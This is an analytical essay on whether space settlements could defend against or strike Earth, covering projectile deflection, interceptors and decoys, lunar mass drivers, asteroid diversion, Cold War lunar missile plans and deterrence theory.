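Changing a projectile's velocity by 1 cm/s moves its point of arrival by about 2.6 km if done three days before it arrives, and by about 170 km if done 200 days before. For a 10-tonne projectile, this takes as much momentum as a 10-gram pellet has at 10 km/s. A shift of 170 km would easily make the projectile miss a town, though it would still hit Mars, which is almost 6,800 km wide.

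In 2022 NASA showed that such pushes are possible by crashing its DART spacecraft, which weighed about 580 kg, into an asteroid 160 m wide. The impact changed the asteroid's speed by about 3 mm/s.

A guided projectile can correct its course, and a small correction is as cheap for the attacker as a small push is for the defenders. If the projectile responds at once, it needs only 1 cm/s to undo a push of 1 cm/s. If it waits, it has to make up for the distance it has already drifted:

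correction = push × (time from push to impact / time left when correcting)

If the defenders push a projectile off course by 1 cm/s 200 days before impact, the attacker needs a correction of 2 m/s with one day left, or 48 m/s with one hour left. An attacker could reserve 200 m/s for corrections by using about 5% of the projectile's starting mass. The defenders would need 20,000 pushes of 1 cm/s to exhaust that reserve if the attacker corrected each one promptly.

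The defenders would do better to break the projectile or wreck its guidance. A projectile that can no longer steer can't correct any leftover sideways speed, and with a week to go, 1 m/s carries it about 600 km off course. The attacker therefore needs fuel, working sensors and enough projectiles to replace those that fail, while the defenders need to reach each one early. The attacker has the simpler navigation problem, because a town on the Moon or Mars has a fixed, known location on the surface.

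An interceptor can hit a projectile too late to protect the settlement. If it shatters the projectile an hour before impact and the pieces fly apart at 10 m/s, they spread over a circle 36 km in radius, and few would land on the settlement. If it does so ten seconds before impact, the circle is only 100 m in radius. Earth's atmosphere would stop many of the smaller pieces, but on the Moon all of them would reach the ground at full speed.

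### How many projectiles get through

Attackers can also overwhelm a defence with numbers, which strategists call saturation. Suppose a settlement has 50 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target, and has to fire them all at once. Against 20 projectiles, the defenders can aim two interceptors at ten of them and three at the other ten. The average number that get through is

10 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.2³ = about 0.5

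There is a 61% chance that none does. Against 100 projectiles, the same interceptors would destroy 40 on average, and 60 would arrive.

Decoys have a similar effect and cost much less. In a vacuum, a light balloon can coast beside a heavy projectile because there is no air to slow it down. If the attacker sends 20 projectiles with 80 perfect decoys, the defenders can shoot at only half of the 100 objects.

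| Attack | Real projectiles that get through, on average |
|---|---|
| 20 projectiles | about 0.5 |
| 20 projectiles and 80 decoys | 12 |
| 20 projectiles and 80 decoys, with 60 decoys recognised | about 3 |
| 100 projectiles | 60 |

Recognising decoys is therefore worth as much as a large stock of interceptors, and a long flight makes them easier to recognise. Sunlight pushes on everything it hits. In a day near Earth's distance from the Sun, it would move a 1 kg balloon with a cross-section of one square metre about 17 km off course, but a dense 100 kg projectile less than 20 m. The attacker can avoid this by releasing the decoys shortly before arrival, but that gives the defenders time to shoot before the decoys appear.

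Time also lets defenders fire once, check the result and fire again only at what they missed. Destroying 20 projectiles this way would take about 25 of the 50 interceptors on average. This method wouldn't help against 100 projectiles, because all 50 interceptors would still destroy only about 40.

The outcome then depends on supply. A lunar settlement that imports its interceptors is at a disadvantage because they have to land softly, while the attacker's projectiles do not. An interceptor can be much lighter than the projectile it destroys, which may offset this disadvantage. A settlement that made its own interceptors could keep up for longer if its factory survived, though it would probably still need sensors and chips from Earth.

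### Evidence from missile defence on Earth

Missile defence offers the closest real evidence. The American system against long-range missiles is designed to hit warheads while they coast through space, where settlers would also have to intercept them. It has succeeded in a little over half of its interception tests since 1999, even though the crews knew roughly what to expect. So hitting a small object at several kilometres per second is possible, but an 80% success rate would be a good result against an enemy trying to prevent interception.

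Interceptors also run out quickly. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, most Iranian missiles failed to get through, but the United States reportedly fired 100 to 150 of its THAAD interceptors, around a quarter of its stock. Factories on Earth can replace them within a few years, but settlers under blockade might not be able to replace theirs at all.

Other parts of the evidence from missile defense on Earth don't apply to space settlements. A long-range missile flies for about half an hour, which leaves little time for a second shot, while a projectile bound for the Moon takes hours or days. On Earth, the atmosphere slows light decoys more than warheads, so they separate during the last minute or so of flight. This effect is weak on Mars and absent on the Moon. Defenders on Earth also have networks of radars and satellites that governments spent decades building,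 and settlers would start without them.

Interceptors based in space have even less of a record. In November 2025 the Space Force invited companies to propose prototypes that would ram missiles in mid-flight, as Breaking Defense's *Space Force to solicit prototype proposals for midcourse space based missile interceptors* (2025) reported. They would target missiles that other interceptors had failed to stop during launch. Such a system has to protect a whole country, and most of its satellites are on the wrong side of the planet at any moment. Settlers defending one town could keep their interceptors on the ground beside it, where every projectile aimed at the town must come within range.

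## Whether settlers could strike Earth

Interceptors run out, so settlers might also want to be able to hit back at Earth. Novelists, astronomers and Cold War planners have suggested three ways: throwing rocks from the Moon, diverting an asteroid, and keeping missiles on the Moon or in deep space. To deter an attack, settlers would first have to be able to build such weapons, and then convince an enemy that they would use them.

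### Rocks thrown from the Moon

In Robert Heinlein's 1966 novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, lunar colonists win independence by bombarding Earth with rocks, using the mass driver (an electromagnetic catapult) that normally ships their grain. A kilogram that leaves the Moon with about 3 MJ reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere with about 61 MJ, 15 times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. By that measure, roughly 70 tonnes of rock equal a kiloton (1,000 tonnes) of TNT, and about 1,000 tonnes equal the Hiroshima bomb.

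Most of this energy never reaches the ground. A projectile falling straight down has to push through about 10 tonnes of air for each square metre of its front. A rough formula for the speed it keeps is

speed at the ground = speed at entry × e^(−a / 2p)

where a is the mass of the air in its way and p is the mass of the projectile, both in tonnes per square metre of cross-section. For a ball of rock one metre wide, p is about 2. It keeps only 8% of its speed and less than 1% of its energy. A ball five metres wide keeps about 60% of its speed and a little over a third of its energy, but it weighs about 200 tonnes.

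The formula also holds only if the rock stays in one piece. When a rock moving at 11 km/s is 20 km up, the air presses on its front with about 100 times normal atmospheric pressure, enough to break many rocks apart. Even the 20 m Chelyabinsk asteroid burst high in the air, and flying glass caused most of the injuries. *Enabling planetary defense* describes a proposal to protect Earth from asteroids by breaking them into pieces less than about 15 m wide and letting the atmosphere absorb them. A piece that size can weigh 5,000 tonnes, far more than any proposed lunar launcher could throw.

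Dense metal delivers more of its energy to the ground. *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers as a Dual-Use Technology* (Sonntag 2026), a report for the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, considers a half-tonne slug of lunar metal that reaches the ground at 3.7 km/s or more. At 3.7 km/s, it delivers 3,400 MJ, equivalent to 0.8 tonnes of TNT and slightly less than two Tomahawk cruise missiles. By then, the slug has lost almost nine-tenths of its original energy to the air. Delivering a kiloton to the ground would take about 1,200 slugs.

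### The launcher and its weak points

Sonntag also describes a launcher for one-tonne loads, with a 147 m barrel of superconducting coils. Including its power supply, refrigerator and radiators, it weighs about 372 tonnes, considerably more than all the cargo in NASA's Moon Base plan. Sonntag estimates that delivering it would take 44 Starship launches, 40 of them tanker flights.

The launcher as described couldn't hit Earth. Its length and acceleration imply a launch speed of about 1.8 km/s, which is enough to put cargo in orbit around the Moon, but a path to Earth requires about 2.5 km/s. Reaching that speed at the same acceleration would require a barrel about 280 m long and about twice as much energy per shot. With 20 megawatts, twice what 1,000 residents used in the earlier example about radiators, the longer launcher could fire roughly every four minutes and launch 1,200 slugs in three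 days. With 350 kilowatts, the lower figure in Sonntag's report, launching that many would take about six months.

Sonntag calls a lunar mass driver an "unassailable, undetectable" platform for a first strike. It produces no rocket plume, and American missile-warning satellites point towards Earth, not the Moon. The first projectiles could travel among ordinary cargo. A counterattack from Earth would take days to arrive, and the launcher could keep firing in the meantime. A layer of lunar soil could protect it from most incoming projectiles.

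These advantages mostly depend on Earth being unprepared. Weapons already in lunar orbit could reach the launcher within about an hour. Soil can cover the barrel but not the radiators, and a shock could disable even a buried barrel by bending it. The launcher can't move, and Sonntag notes that its location limits the paths its cargo can take, so Earth would know where to look. The slugs would take three to five days to arrive, and a good survey telescope can see a one-metre object at those distances if the lighting is right. Pappalardo, in *Should We Worry About a War in Space With China?*, argued that a country under attack from the Moon could see the rocks coming and intercept them, or at least retaliate. In Heinlein's novel, Earth's forces bomb the catapult, and the rebels can keep fighting only because they have secretly built a second one.

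A launcher is most vulnerable before it is finished. Sonntag suggests that an opponent could sabotage the site, tamper with the control software or stop the parts from leaving Earth. Settlers would therefore be most likely to have a mass driver if somebody on Earth had already paid for one to carry cargo.

Each slug would also need guidance to correct its course, because an error of 1 cm/s at launch is enough to make it miss a building by more than 2 km. Sonntag allows up to half of each one-tonne load for this. The electronics would have to survive more than 1,000 times Earth's gravity during launch, and they would probably come from Earth for a long time.

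Satellites are easier to damage than cities, because no air protects them. Even a small object arriving from the Moon would cross their orbits at several kilometres per second. But satellites are small and move fast, so an unguided rock would almost certainly miss. Sonntag expects that weapons able to home in on satellites would have to come from Earth until industry in space caught up with Earth's.

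### Lunar mass drivers in 2026

Nobody has built a mass driver on the Moon, but engineers have been designing them since the 1970s to supply space settlements with raw material. *The Lunar Gas Gun Mass Driver*, part of an early settlement study, compares two ways of moving 10 million tonnes of lunar material in ten years. An electromagnetic track would throw small loads very often on precise paths, while a gas gun would throw large loads less often and less precisely. Neither would make a good weapon against Earth, because the track's small loads would burn up in the atmosphere and the gas gun would have trouble hitting a chosen target.

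The most prominent current plan is SpaceX's mass driver for launching AI satellites, which Osmonbekov reported. Handmer (2026), in *How to build a lunar mass driver*, points out that very few things can be made in space and sold on Earth at a profit, which was a basic problem for earlier proposals. If demand for computing in orbit is small, there may be no reason to build the mass driver.

Other companies are working on related machines, though most of the money goes into launching from Earth. According to Sonntag, Auriga Space raised $5 million in 2023 for a track on the ground that would replace a rocket's first stage. SpinLaunch, which throws payloads from a spinning arm, has reported no public flight tests since September 2022 and has turned to building satellites. Electromagnetic Launch has patented a superconducting launcher. In 2024, Chinese researchers proposed a rotating launcher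 less than 100 m across to send lunar material to Earth, using about 1.3 megawatt-hours per launch. All of these designs are for carrying cargo, but Heinlein's settlers used a cargo catapult to bombard Earth.

### Diverted asteroids

An asteroid is already moving fast enough to do enormous damage, so an attacker only has to change its path. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, warned that any technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. They admitted that the second task is harder, but thought the difference was less than "orders of magnitude". This risk became known as the deflection dilemma. Sagan compared it to Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh to improve their health and so removed their barrier against enemies (Skeptic, *An Uneasy Alliance Over*).

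Sagan and Ostro, who had large asteroids in mind, estimated that one about 1.5 km wide would hit Earth with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people. Astronomers then knew of only about 100 asteroids a kilometre or more across that crossed Earth's orbit. Sagan and Ostro thought that about one of these a century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into Earth. Diverting the best candidate would have taken nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons. They wrote that with a nearly complete catalogue of some 2,000 such objects, finding a suitable one and sending it to Earth might take only a few years. They supported making the catalogue but wanted to wait for a real threat before developing ways to move asteroids.

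Astronomers have since found nearly all the large asteroids that come near Earth, and NASA has tested a way to push one. Even so, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a paper from the charitable adviser Founders Pledge, argues that Sagan overstated the danger. (SSSB stands for small solar system body.) A defender can protect Earth by pushing an asteroid in almost any direction, but an attacker has to hit Earth, and usually a particular part of it. If an attacker puts an asteroid on course for Earth, defenders can push it off again. The asteroid also arrives months or years after the attacker decides to use it, when the quarrel may be over.

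The paper quotes the RAND study of space weapons by Preston and colleagues, who were more optimistic about finding smaller asteroids. They thought that an attacker who waited a month or two could routinely find one suitable for a strike equal to tens of kilotons or many megatons. But diverting it would take an extensive system of spacecraft, and months or more would pass between the decision and the impact. They concluded that asteroids might be "of only academic interest" to countries that already had nuclear weapons. That reasoning doesn't apply to settlers without nuclear weapons, but they would also lack the spacecraft to divert one.

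### What DART showed

The DART impact gives a sense of how hard it is to move an asteroid. Its 160 m target, Dimorphos, circles a larger asteroid called Didymos. The impact shortened each orbit by about 33 minutes, from just under 12 hours. Later analyses found that debris thrown back from the crater added to the push, probably making it two to five times as strong as the push from the spacecraft alone.

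The push still changed Dimorphos's velocity by only about 3 mm/s. If Dimorphos orbited the Sun alone, that would shift it by about 900 km in ten years. But gravity binds it to Didymos, and the pair has more than 100 times the mass of Dimorphos, so their shared path would shift by less than 10 km.

An asteroid the size of Dimorphos would hit Earth with the energy of 100 megatons or more. If one were due to pass at the Moon's distance in ten years, these figures suggest that making it hit Earth would take roughly 400 impacts like DART's. Deflecting one headed for the centre of Earth in the same time would take about seven. (Pushes along an asteroid's direction of travel build up about three times faster than this calculation assumes, but that helps both sides.) Attack would therefore take more than ten times as many impacts as defence for this asteroid, though Sagan and Ostro's claim works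 better for asteroids that already pass very close to Earth, which are rare.

The extra push from debris is also a bigger problem for an attacker. Defenders don't mind if they push an asteroid harder than expected, but an attacker who pushed too hard would miss Earth. The attacker could correct the error with further pushes, though each would take another spacecraft and more time to measure the result. An asteroid that arrived at the wrong hour could also hit the wrong country, because Earth's rotation moves its surface at up to 1,670 km an hour.

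Even predicting the path of an undisturbed asteroid can be difficult. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and initially gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Its possible impact points lay along a corridor crossing several countries. Astronomers ruled out an impact after more observations. Kendal and colleagues write that practical constraints have mostly discredited the early fear of asteroids being redirected as weapons in conflicts on Earth.

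The political scientist Daniel Deudney stressed in his book *Dark Skies* that settlers would not suffer from the dust and cold after a large impact on Earth, whereas an attacker on Earth might. According to Founders Pledge's paper, bombardment might become more attractive to some settlements, but they would be unlikely to see everyone on Earth as an enemy. Settlers who still imported parts and medicines from Earth would also be destroying their suppliers.

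Living in the asteroid belt wouldn't help settlers much in striking Earth. Putting a near-Earth asteroid on a collision course may require changing its speed by only centimetres or metres per second, but sending an object from Ceres to Earth takes a change of about 4.9 km/s. An asteroid the size of Dimorphos weighs about 4 million tonnes, and no foreseeable engine could change its speed by that much. Settlers in the belt would therefore need the same near-Earth asteroids as everyone else, and Earth's spacecraft could reach those sooner.

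### Missiles on the Moon

American officers once hoped to keep nuclear missiles on the Moon, where a Soviet surprise attack couldn't destroy them. In 1948, *Collier's* magazine published a description by the astronomer Robert Richardson of rockets striking Earth from the Moon. Ten years later, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Brigadier General Homer Boushey of the US Air Force told an audience in Washington that the Moon offered "a retaliation base of unequaled advantage".

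Boushey thought such a base would leave the Soviet Union without a good way to attack, according to *"He Who Controls the Moon Controls the Earth" (1958)* (2015). If the Soviets struck the United States first, missiles from the Moon would hit them about 48 hours later. If they fired at the Moon first, their rockets' exhaust would be visible from the base, and the United States would retaliate before the rockets arrived. The Space Review's *Take off and nuke the site from orbit* reports that Lieutenant General Donald Putt told Congress missiles might be catapulted from deep shafts on the Moon. The US Army planned its own lunar outpost, Project Horizon, in 1959. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, quotes the Army's argument that a force on the Moon would be extremely difficult for an enemy to eliminate.

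Lee DuBridge, president of the California Institute of Technology, called the idea nonsense. The Press' *Scientist Says Moon Strategy Is Nonsense* (1958) reported his three main objections. It made no sense to carry a warhead 240,000 miles to the Moon and then shoot it 240,000 miles back at a target 5,000 miles away. The warhead would take five days to return, and the war might be over by then. And if American rockets could land people and equipment on the Moon, Soviet rockets could deliver a hydrogen bomb to the same spot.

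DuBridge's first objection is weaker for settlers, who already live on the Moon and have nowhere nearer to put their missiles, although the warheads might still have to come from Earth. The five days in his second objection are about right for a trip that uses the least energy, but a slightly faster launch cuts the time to about three. Settlers could still use a slow weapon to retaliate if it survived the first attack, but not to stop an attack already on its way. The third objection remains serious. Boushey assumed that the attack would come from Earth and give the base two days' warning, but weapons already in lunar orbit would give it less than an hour. To protect their missiles, the settlers would have to bury them deeply, spread them out or hide them.

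### Missiles hidden in deep space

Robert Salkeld's book *War and Space* (1970) proposed hiding the missiles. According to *Orbital Dominance* (2008), a review on the blog The Cepia Club, Salkeld thought small nuclear platforms in deep space or on the Moon would be so hard to find that no surprise attack could destroy them all. They would survive even if the attacker destroyed every missile silo and bomber base in the United States. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after an attack a second-strike capability.

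In 1980, *Military Implications of an SPS* similarly argued that small platforms beyond geostationary orbit could use modest amounts of propellant to make their orbits unpredictable for months at a time, and then attack from almost any direction.

Telescopes have improved since then, but a small, dark object a few million kilometres away would still be hard to find. Keeping a weapons platform ready would be harder than hiding it, because weapons need maintenance and any visit or engine burn could reveal the platform's position. The platform could listen for orders without transmitting, but then the settlers wouldn't know whether it still worked. A strike on Earth would also take days, or weeks from much farther out than the Moon.

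### Why the lunar missile plans ended

In 1958 the Air Force asked contractors to study a lunar base. Boeing proposed sending 116 men to the Moon by 1973, at a cost of $30 billion by the end of 1967. The Apollo programme later cost about $24 billion and landed twelve men. Several contractors concluded that satellites in Earth orbit could observe the planet better than a telescope on the Moon, which left retaliation as one of the few military uses that still looked promising. But the plans for weapons stayed vague. Task & Purpose found that an Air Force paper on a lunar system for bombarding Earth specified little about the weapons except their accuracy.

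Submarines then offered a cheaper way to keep missiles safe. The US Navy had launched its first Polaris missile submarine by 1960, and by 1967 it had spent $64 billion on 41 submarines and 5,000 missiles, according to The Space Review. The Air Force could never have put more than a few missiles on the Moon. The leading American theorists of nuclear deterrence didn't write about lunar bases. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961 and cut many expensive projects, probably ended the studies, according to The Space Review. Historians can't be sure, because they have never found the study of a lunar missile system.

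Politics also worked against the plans. In May 1961 President Kennedy set a civilian goal of landing Americans on the Moon, and talk of a military base faded. The United States also wanted other countries to accept its spy satellites. As *The Province of All Mankind* explains, this was easier if the United States treated the satellites as peaceful and avoided more aggressive space projects. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans both nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon.

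Not all of these reasons would apply to settlers. They would have no oceans to hide submarines in, and if they had broken with Earth they might ignore the treaty. But the cost of carrying weapons to the Moon would be at least as great a problem for a small town as it was for the US Air Force.

### What a settlement of thousands could build

A lunar settlement of a few thousand people could probably operate a mass driver but not build one from scratch. It could dig the trench, cast metal slugs and perhaps make the heavy frame, but the superconducting coils, power electronics and guidance systems would have to come from Earth. If a company had already installed a mass driver that could launch cargo fast enough to reach Earth, the settlers could turn it into a weapon with far less outside help. They could then destroy individual buildings, but they would have to fire thousands of slugs to do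 as much damage as one small nuclear weapon, and the mass driver would have to survive that long.

Diverting an asteroid would require industry on roughly the scale of a great power's. It takes many interplanetary spacecraft, or nuclear explosives if the asteroid is large, and years of precise tracking. Settlers would have to do this while a power with more rockets tried to undo their work.

A lunar settlement that made its own propellant might well have rockets able to reach Earth, because leaving the Moon takes so little energy, but nuclear warheads would be much harder to obtain. Sonntag puts a modern American warhead at under 300 kg, with a yield of about 300 kilotons. That is as much energy as some 370,000 of the metal slugs would deliver to the ground. Lunar soil contains a little uranium, but enriching it takes specialized equipment that Sonntag expects others to notice. Pakistan and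 North Korea, with tens of millions of people each, took decades to develop nuclear weapons. A town of thousands would almost certainly have to get its warheads from an ally on Earth.

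## Whether the threat of retaliation would protect a settlement

Settlers who obtained weapons able to reach Earth would want them for deterrence by punishment, which means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. Deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, doesn't require any means of striking Earth. American and French strategists developed much of deterrence theory in the 1950s and 1960s, with nuclear-armed states in mind. Nobody has tried deterrence between worlds, so applying the theory to settlers means arguing from Cold War history.

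### What deterrence requires

Deterrence by punishment requires weapons that survive an attack, damage that the attacker won't accept, and a threat that the attacker believes. A simple inequality combines them. An attack pays only if

gain > probability of retaliation × cost of retaliation

The probability of retaliation depends on several steps. In 1959 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out that a retaliating force has to survive the first blow, receive the order to fire, reach the enemy and get through its defences. If settlers have a 40% chance of still having a usable weapon after an attack, a 50% chance of deciding to fire it and a 50% chance of getting it through, the probability of retaliation is

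0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%

Suppose a power on Earth expects to gain $50 billion by seizing a propellant plant on the Moon. The amounts in the table are invented to show how the inequality works.

| Settlers' threat | Probability of retaliation | Cost to the attacker | Average cost | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal slugs fired at industrial buildings | 100% | $20 billion | $20 billion | Yes |
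| A nuclear warhead fired at a city | 10% | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | No |
| The same warhead, if the attacker can probably destroy it first | 2% | $1,000 billion | $20 billion | Yes |

The inequality leaves out the cost of the attack itself. It also assumes that leaders weigh average losses as an insurance company would, but most would probably fear losing a city more than the average suggests.

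How much damage an attacker would find unacceptable is hard to estimate. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen 2013), a paper about war between star systems, cites a study's estimate that the ability to destroy any ten cities would be enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities had 24.5 million residents, about 8% of the population. Others have suggested that a million deaths would be enough. A town with a mass driver could not do damage on that scale, but those estimates come from a rivalry between great powers with much at stake.

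### How a weak side can deter a strong one

Pierre Gallois, a French air force general, argued around 1960 that a small nuclear force could protect a medium-sized country from a superpower. He reasoned that France could deter the Soviet Union by threatening more damage than conquering France was worth, even if it couldn't destroy the Soviet Union.

By this argument, a settlement is safer if the power on Earth has little to gain from it. If that power stood to gain $50 billion and the chance of retaliation were 10%, the settlers would need to threaten more than $500 billion of damage. A nuclear warhead aimed at a large city would probably do that much damage, but a thousand metal slugs probably wouldn't.

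But a power that let one settlement break away might expect others to follow, so it could spend far more on suppressing the rebellion than the settlement's machines and exports were worth.

The settlers' weapons could also give a power on Earth a new reason to attack. Korhonen points out that destroying a civilization that can never be a threat doesn't make the attacker safer. Once the victim might become dangerous, an attacker may prefer to strike early. In 1954 an American military study group presented President Eisenhower with a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had many hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower did not follow it. But in 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor, fearing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. Settlers would be in the most danger while they were building their deterrent, because it would alarm people on Earth before it could protect anyone.

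### Weapons that an attacker can destroy first

In Korhonen's model, an attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies the right targets, hits them, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and faces no third party willing to step in:

probability of punishment = 1 − (identified × hit × destroyed × no third party)

If the attacker is 95% sure of each, it still has an 18.5% chance of being punished. At 90%, the chance is 34%.

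These figures overstate how well the threat of retaliation would protect a settlement. Korhonen's attacker has to find an alien civilization's habitats many light years away, using information that is centuries old. A power on Earth would know exactly where a lunar town was and might have delivered the town's reactor. If it had a 99% chance of success at each of three steps, finding, hitting and destroying the settlers' weapons, and no third party intervened, its chance of being punished would be only about 3%.

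Settlers would be more likely to keep some weapons after an attack if they scattered and hid them. If they had ten launchers at ten separate sites, and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, there would be a 40% chance that at least one survived. One heavy strike might destroy all ten if they stood together in the town. But a small settlement would struggle to keep crews, power and spare parts at ten secret sites, especially if an enemy were watching from orbit.

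Weapons that can't survive an attack may be worse than having none. Their owners have to fire early or lose them, and the enemy knows this, so each side has a reason to shoot first in a crisis.

### Threats that would kill the settlers

Even if the weapons survived, the attacker might not believe that the settlers would use them. Critics of the French force asked whether a French president would order a strike on Moscow knowing that France would then be destroyed. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, called small independent nuclear forces dangerous, expensive and lacking in credibility.

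Settlers would face the same problem in a more extreme form. A town that depends on a few machines for air could lose everyone in a single counterattack. If the power on Earth stopped sending spare parts, it would know that firing on a city in response would be suicidal for the settlers. After an attack that killed most of the residents, the survivors would have less to lose, but they might need rescue from Earth after bombing it. The threat of retaliation is therefore most believable against an attempt to destroy the settlement and least believable against coercion, which is easier for a power on Earth and probably more tempting.

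Settlers could make their threat more believable by automating retaliation. In the essay *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen imagines a fleet waiting silently in deep space and listening for a regular signal from home. If the signal stops, the fleet sets off to take revenge. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for passing on launch orders. With an arrangement like this, however, a broken transmitter or a solar storm could start a war by accident. Settlers would also have to tell the enemy about the system for it to work as a deterrent.

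A guided projectile takes days to travel from the Moon to Earth, so the settlement could steer it away if the enemy backed down. Launching it would therefore be less final than firing a missile on Earth, and a threat to launch would be easier to believe. But the enemy could use those days to intercept the projectile or destroy the settlement.

### Mutual fragility and the lethality of war

Crawford and Baxter argue that settlers should not try to win their freedom by war, because interplanetary cultures control so much energy that a war of liberation would threaten the survival of the human species. They want a political framework that guarantees the liberty of settlements without war. Cockell (2015), in *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, likewise suggests that kinetic weapons might rule out war for an entire civilization.

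A war's death toll would depend on how much energy the two sides control. A 1,000-tonne ship moving at 10 km/s has about as much energy as 12,000 tonnes of TNT, slightly less than the Hiroshima bomb. About eight million such ships would match the energy of the asteroid that Sagan and Ostro thought would kill more than a billion people. At 1,000 km/s, a speed far beyond any existing engine, about 840 ships would be enough. Crawford and Baxter's warning therefore fits a Solar System with much faster ships, or one where people routinely move asteroids. In a war between Earth and a town of a few thousand people, nearly all the danger would be to the town. That gives the settlers a strong reason not to start a war, but it does little to restrain the power on Earth.

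Cockell's hope that mutual fragility will keep the peace has a similar weakness. The reasoning works well inside a settlement, where rebels and rulers breathe the same air. Cockell (2016), in *Dissent, Revolution and Liberty Beyond Earth*, warned that a revolution that damaged the structure and let out the air might kill everyone. Both sides therefore have reason to avoid explosives. But people on Earth don't share the settlers' air, and they could survive losing a city far more easily than the settlers could survive losing their town.

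Nautilus argues that a settlement on Mars would be too fragile to start a war until people had made the planet habitable. If so, Earth would have little to fear from it. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* similarly predicts that settlers would avoid pointless provocations because their settlements would be fragile.

Two settlements would be more evenly matched, but they might still go to war. During the Cold War, each superpower's cities were vulnerable while many of its missiles were safe in submarines, so neither side could gain much by attacking first. If both settlements kept their missiles inside fragile towns, whichever fired first might destroy the other's weapons along with its people.

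### Deudney's warning and Crawford's federation

Deudney expects a settled Solar System to be violent. In a review of *Dark Skies*, Perkovich (2022) quotes his complaint that supporters of expansion have hardly considered whether large-scale violence would come with it. Fenwick (2022) explains Deudney's argument in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*. Distance would make it impossible to govern the settlements together. Their people would develop different values and, as they adapted to life off Earth, different bodies, and these differences would lead to conflict. Earth would be especially exposed because of its deep gravity well. Deudney therefore wants to put off settlement for at least several centuries.

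*Not so dark skies* replies that space has enough energy and raw material that nobody would need to fight over resources. It also criticises Deudney for never quantifying the threats, and concludes that no one can say whether settlement would make war more or less likely. These points seem fair, but people have often fought over independence, religion and prestige, which abundant resources can't supply.

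Deudney's argument is more convincing for many large, independent settlements than for the first small ones. A young settlement would have little to throw at Earth, and Earth would have most of the rockets needed to stop it.

Another part of his argument does apply to early settlements. He fears that threats from space would push a world government on Earth towards totalitarianism. If he is right, settlers who armed themselves in case Earth became a tyranny might help to make it one. The Space Review's article casts doubt on this by arguing that the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and other totalitarian states faced no significantly greater threats than countries such as Britain and Switzerland, which stayed free. The comparison isn't decisive, because threats could contribute to tyranny in some countries without producing it everywhere.

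Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, agrees with Deudney that a lawless expansion into space would be dangerous, but proposes a federal government rather than staying on Earth. The federation would handle only what its members couldn't manage alone, and each settlement would join when it was founded. Federal laws would protect settlers from local dictators as well as from each other. Crawford (2015), in *Interplanetary federalism*, had already argued that only a federal system could reduce the risk of war while protecting cultural diversity and individual rights.

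Crawford's main example of a federation is the United States, which grew from 13 states to 50 with only one war between them. Crawford writes that Hawaii might as well be a colony on Mars as far as federal institutions are concerned. Distance does not rule out a federation either, because a message reaches Mars within about 20 minutes, while a message from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787.

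That comparison works better for making laws than for enforcing them. In 1787 soldiers could travel about as fast as a letter. A court on Earth could send a ruling to Mars in minutes, but its officers would normally need most of a year to get there.

The one exception in Crawford's example, the American Civil War, matters even more to settlers. It began after Southern states tried to leave the union to preserve slavery, and the federal government forced them back. Crawford argues that federation prevented many other wars, which may well be true, but a federation that keeps the peace among its members may also fight to stop them leaving. Federation would therefore help settlers who wanted fair treatment within a larger state more than those who wanted independence.

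A federation also has to exist before a dispute begins. Crawford suggests starting with a stronger United Nations and a world space agency, then working towards a world government over roughly the next century. If a dictatorship had already taken control of Earth, settlers could hardly appeal to a federal court. Crawford accepts that no constitution can rule out failure and notes that even American democracy has recently been under considerable strain.

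### Whether striking first would pay

The philosopher Forrest Landry has argued that war between Earth and an established colony on Mars would be inevitable. The delay in communication would cause their cultures, and then their technologies, to drift apart. Eventually neither world could keep track of the other's weapons. Each would know only that the other could destroy it at any moment, without warning or any possible defence, so one of them would certainly strike first.

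Critics replied that a fleet heading for a planet would be visible well in advance, so a first strike would have no advantage. They also questioned whether the two worlds' technologies would diverge at all. News of a public invention would take at most 22 minutes to travel between them, and a spy's report about a secret one would take at most 22 minutes longer than it does on Earth. Others objected that a single ship could release thousands of warheads and decoys, too many for the defenders to shoot down.

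That objection doesn't restore the advantage of surprise. Defenders can deter an attack they can't stop, as long as they have time to fire their own weapons before it arrives. Settlers on Mars would have time even if they first noticed a small projectile when it was three days away. A surprise attack works if the victim doesn't see it coming or if the attacker's weapons are already in orbit nearby. Landry's claim that there would be no warning is wrong for most attacks sent from one planet to another, but it could be nearly right for weapons already orbiting above the settlement.

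Long flights also reduce the danger of a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether a satellite warning of American missiles was real. He correctly judged that it was false. Settlers who thought they had seen a projectile ten days away could measure its path again and ask Earth about it. Korhonen argues that when weapons take decades to travel between star systems, nobody has to keep large forces ready to fire at once, so accidents and sabotage are less likely.

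### Attacks that nobody can trace

A threat to retaliate works only if the victim knows who attacked. *Colder Wars* argues that this is why nuclear deterrence would fail between star systems. On Earth, satellites can trace a missile to the country that launched it, and the debris from a smuggled bomb can reveal where its uranium or plutonium came from. But an enemy could attack a star system with an icy body from that system's own outskirts, and the wreckage might not reveal who sent it. An attacker could even frame another system by taking an object from there and sending it towards the victims.

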